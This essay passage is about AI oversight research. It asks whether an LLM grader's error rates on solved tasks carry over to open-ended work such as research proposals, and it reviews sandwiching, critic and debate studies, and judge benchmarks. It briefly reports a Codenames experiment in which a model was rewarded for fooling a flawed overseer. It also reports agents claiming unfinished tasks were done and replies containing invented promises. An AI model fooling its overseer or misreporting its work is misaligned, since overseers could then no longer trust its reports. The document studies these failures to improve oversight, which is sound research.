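Much of the work that developers want graded, such as research proposals, advice and long reports, has no solver that can determine how well the agent did. The audit is useful for these tasks only if a grader's errors on solved tasks are evidence about its errors on open ones.

A developer could draw conclusions of very different strength from the same audit. The most cautious is that a grader that failed on solved tasks is unfit for open ones. A stronger conclusion is that if one grader is more accurate than another on solved tasks, it will also be more accurate on open ones. The strongest is that the error rates carry over, so the developer can use them to correct agents' scores on open tasks.

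Correcting scores this way can make them less accurate. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 on solved tasks, but on research reports its specificity is only 0.60 while its sensitivity stays the same. If half of an agent's reports are good, its raw score would be 65%. Correcting that with the audit's rates gives (0.65 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 69%, which is further from the true 50%. Fiedler found errors of this kind when using one set of error rates to correct the scores of two agents that answered the same questions, and a new task is a bigger change than a new agent.

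### Why failure on solved tasks matters

A Nim position gives the grader all the facts, a short rule and one standard of correctness. If a grader can find the winning moves when playing but still approves losing moves in an agent's run, it is failing to compare the work with the standard. Grading a research report requires the same comparison, but the evidence is scattered and the standard is vaguer, so the grader seems unlikely to do better there.

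The causes of many grading errors also have little to do with the subject. Judges of computer-use runs often passed an unfinished task because the agent said it was done, and Mohammadi's step-by-step judge passed most of the replies that contained an invented promise. Research reports contain unsupported claims too. If a grader accepts such claims in a solved domain, a developer has good reason to expect it to accept them elsewhere.

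### Testing oversight where somebody knows the answer

The other argument for solved tasks is that researchers can't measure whether oversight works unless somebody knows the right answer. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses tasks that a weak overseer can't judge reliably but a stronger reference can. The weak overseer supervises a model with whatever help the oversight method provides, and researchers then check the result against the reference. The name comes from the model's position between the weak overseer and the reference. The reference is usually a human expert, but in a solved domain it can be a program.

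One controlled experiment used a simplified version of the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a clue and a guesser tries to pick the good words before hitting a bad one. The researchers trained a small language model to give clues. The overseers were short programs, some with deliberate flaws. In some runs, a critic model pointed out bad words that the guesser might pick. With a flawless overseer and no critic, the clues earned 3.29 points on average.

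| Overseer's flaw | Critic | True score | True score with an added reward for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores two of the four bad words | No | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Ignores two of the four bad words | Yes | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Underrates the risk from two bad words | No | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Underrates the risk from two bad words | Yes | 2.60 | 2.40 |

In the first row, the overseer's estimated score of 4.22 gave no sign that anything was wrong. The critic fully corrected for the ignored words, producing the same results as a flawless overseer with a critic. It didn't correct the tendency to underrate a risk. The overseer with that flaw gave correct verdicts 72% of the time, compared with 91% for the one that ignored words. A developer who wants to apply such a result to tasks without exact answers therefore has to know which flaw the overseer has on those tasks. The experiment can't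 show this, because the researchers chose the flaws.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a similar kind of help for LLM judges. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, whose answers a program can check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged the answer. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

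In the main tests, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. Where it helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the false rejection rate barely changed. A single critique without rebuttals gave most of the benefit.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. They treat this as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs, and they say nobody knows whether it holds on tasks that a program can't check. A developer also needs correct answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. An audit in a solved domain can establish this, but the developer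 then has to assume that the critic keeps its advantage on open work.

### Why passing is weaker evidence

A grader can pass an audit by solving each problem itself and comparing its answer with the agent's, which Zhou and colleagues found judges often do. It can't do this with a research proposal, which has no answer to work out in advance. The audit would then have measured a skill the grader can't use on proposals, and wouldn't have tested the method it uses instead. Private, newly generated problems don't fix this, because a grader that doesn't recognize a problem may still be able to solve it.

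Solved tasks also have unusually clear criteria. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgment is systematically flawed on others, such as deciding what the results of a safety test imply about how a model will behave after release.

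Collecting human labels doesn't solve the problem for tasks without exact answers, because reviewers can share the same mistake. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, so a panel of them would have agreed on a wrong verdict. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues mainly discuss training research agents on easier tasks in the hope that the skill will carry over to harder ones. They object that nobody can measure the carryover directly without being able to evaluate the real task, and this objection applies equally to audits.

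They also warn against counting related evidence as independent. Ten papers that share one mistaken assumption can look like ten separate confirmations. Similarly, three graders trained on similar data may all pass a bad report for the same reason.

One way around the problem is to avoid tasks without exact answers. When Anthropic built AI agents to search for fixes to alignment failures, it chose problems where an objective benchmark could measure whether a fix worked. This avoids relying on fallible judgments of each fix, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

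Experiments on training give some evidence of a gap between tasks with and without exact answers, but it is indirect because they tested what models write rather than how well they grade. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with a reward model on chat prompts improved mathematics almost as much as training with exact checks on mathematics did. Training with exact checks also improved performance on open-ended tasks, but those gains leveled off whatever prompts the researchers used.

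Open-ended work can also fail by leaving something out, such as a caveat. A move in Nim can't fail this way. Skipping the eligibility check at the support desk could be labeled exactly as an error, but only because a written procedure required the check. A report that never considers an alternative explanation may not break any written rule.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven judges handle omissions. It started from questions with known answers and paired a correct explanation with one containing a single planted error. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct explanation on 139 hard pairs.

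| Judge | All pairs | Invented facts | Omitted qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

The rank correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy on omissions was −0.33. Llama and GPT-4o-mini, which Li and colleagues describe as the judges most sensitive to omissions, were not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A more natural reading is that no judge could detect these omissions and that several tended to prefer the explanation with the qualification missing.

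Only 30 of the pairs contained omissions, and the set was designed to be hard. On the full collection of 2,092 items, most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of error. All seven models are also at least a year old. Still, nobody could have predicted their accuracy on omissions from their overall scores.

### The same judges on different tasks

Researchers could settle the question by testing many graders on both a solved domain and an open task with trustworthy labels, then correlating their error rates on the two. No published study appears to have done this.

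Li and colleagues come closest. They ran their seven judges on six sets of paired responses, including JudgeBench, which has objective labels, and MT-Bench, which has human preferences. On each set, they measured how often a judge picked the better response in both presentation orders. The judges' rankings on this measure were similar across the sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation between JudgeBench and MT-Bench was statistically significant, which requires a value of at least 0.79 with seven judges.

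This is weak evidence that a better grader on exact tasks also tends to be better on open ones. With only seven judges, a measured correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.1. The judges also ranged from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost any test would separate models that far apart in ability, so the result is much less useful to a developer choosing between two strong graders. Rankings by type of error carried over only partly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the planted errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on JudgeBench.

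Error rates can change a great deal even when the ranking stays the same. JudgeBench-Pro resembles JudgeBench but adds features meant to mislead the judge. The seven judges ranked the same on both benchmarks, but the share of pairs they judged correctly in both presentation orders fell by an average of 31 percentage points on JudgeBench-Pro. It fell from 87% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 66% to 16% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

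*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured reward models' accuracy on both exact labels and human preferences, used them to train language models, and had people vote on the results. Accuracy on human preferences better predicted those votes. The paper's explanation is that correctness and preference don't always align. An exact audit may therefore be a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants responses that people like.

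Developers can make open-ended work more like a solved task by splitting it into yes-or-no requirements. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labeled requirements of this kind. Some requirements applied to research reports of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and the rest to records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,000 tokens.

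| Judge | Research reports: balanced accuracy | Coding agents: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 91.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges did about as well as the annotators. The rank correlation between the two columns across all 18 judges is about 0.85, so again the order mostly carried over, but the error rates did not. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was only two points behind GPT-5.4 on research reports, with a J of 0.79, but almost 19 points behind on coding agents, where its J fell to 0.42. A developer who had tested it only on reports would have badly overestimated how well it judges coding agents.

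These results are encouraging for the parts of open-ended work that people can write down as requirements. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that called for a subjective preference. People had also decided in advance what to check, so the judges never had to notice that an important requirement was missing.

Without such a list, judges can disagree widely even when each one scores consistently. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) had five judges score conversations on subjective qualities. The standard deviation between judges averaged 1.44 points, compared with 0.10 between two runs of the same judge. Running the same judge again would therefore add little, and no answer key shows which of the five is right.

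### Judging research proposals

The hardest open task with published results is probably choosing between research proposals. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

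Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing alone can easily produce anything from 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on a more exact task. On expert-graded olympiad proofs, where guessing also scores 50%, their balanced accuracies were 82% and 83%. If the researchers' preferences are a fair standard, a developer who chose either model to screen research proposals because of those scores would have got judgments about as accurate as guessing.

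That condition may not hold, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. They also had little time, with about six minutes scheduled to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

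Some of the models' errors also came from applying the wrong criterion. Each proposal responded to a question, and the models focused on how well it answered that question even though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. An audit in an exactly solved domain could have revealed that the models were sensitive to order, but probably not that they focused too much on the question.

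Measured outcomes would make better labels than opinions, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) shows that some research judgment can be scored this way. It scored models on eight research problems by how well their experiments worked. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the experimental computing. This is consistent with the poor results on proposals, because designing an experiment and learning from its result is a different skill from judging a plan in advance.

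Good benchmark scores don't guarantee good open-ended work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### What each audit result permits

The evidence supports rejecting a grader that fails an audit much more strongly than it supports approving one that passes. The proposed rule below reflects this, but nobody has tested it.

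| Result | Reasonable use on open tasks | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on items the grader can solve | None, unless people check every verdict | Dismissing the failure because the open task is different |
| Failed only on items it can't solve | A trial against human labels | Ruling it out for all other work |
| Passed | Checking explicit requirements, with spot checks by people; a place on the shortlist for a human-labeled trial | Unsupervised verdicts on overall quality; correcting scores with the audit's error rates |
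| Passed, and did well on a human-labeled sample of the open task | Scoring that kind of task, with error rates from the sample | Scoring other kinds of task, or much stronger agents |

A grader may pass a losing Connect Four move because it can't play the game or because it grades badly. The auditor can tell these failures apart by asking the grader to solve each item in a separate query. If it passes losing moves in positions it plays correctly, the fault is in its grading. If it can't play Connect Four, it may still be good at checking whether a report's citations support its claims.

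The human-labeled sample has to come from the open task. A high reliability score cannot replace that sample, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, because the score depends partly on which items the judge happened to grade.

A small sample can reveal a large rise in a grader's error rate, but it can't confirm that the rate is still low. Suppose a grader had a false acceptance rate of 5% on solved tasks, and experts then find 60 poor reports for it to grade. If it passes nine of them, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate is 8% to 26%, so the 5% clearly hasn't carried over. If it passes four, the interval is 3% to 16%, which is consistent with the old rate but also with one three times as high.

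The auditor should measure how often the experts agree before using their labels. If the experts err independently, as in the earlier calculation for proof markers, a perfect grader would match 62% of one expert's verdicts when the experts agree 53% of the time, and 87% when they agree 77% of the time. Discussion can reduce careless mistakes, as it did for the research proposals. Keeping only the confident verdicts also raises agreement, but it limits the sample to clear cases, and the grader will probably make more errors on the cases left out.

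None of this is enough when the experts share a mistaken belief. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for such tasks: work that specialists can judge easily but non-specialists can't, and finished research whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. For the second, an auditor could give a grader the original proposals, ask which would succeed, and compare its answers with what happened. The labels would be less exact than a solver's, because a good project can fail through bad luck, but they wouldn't depend on what reviewers thought of the proposals.
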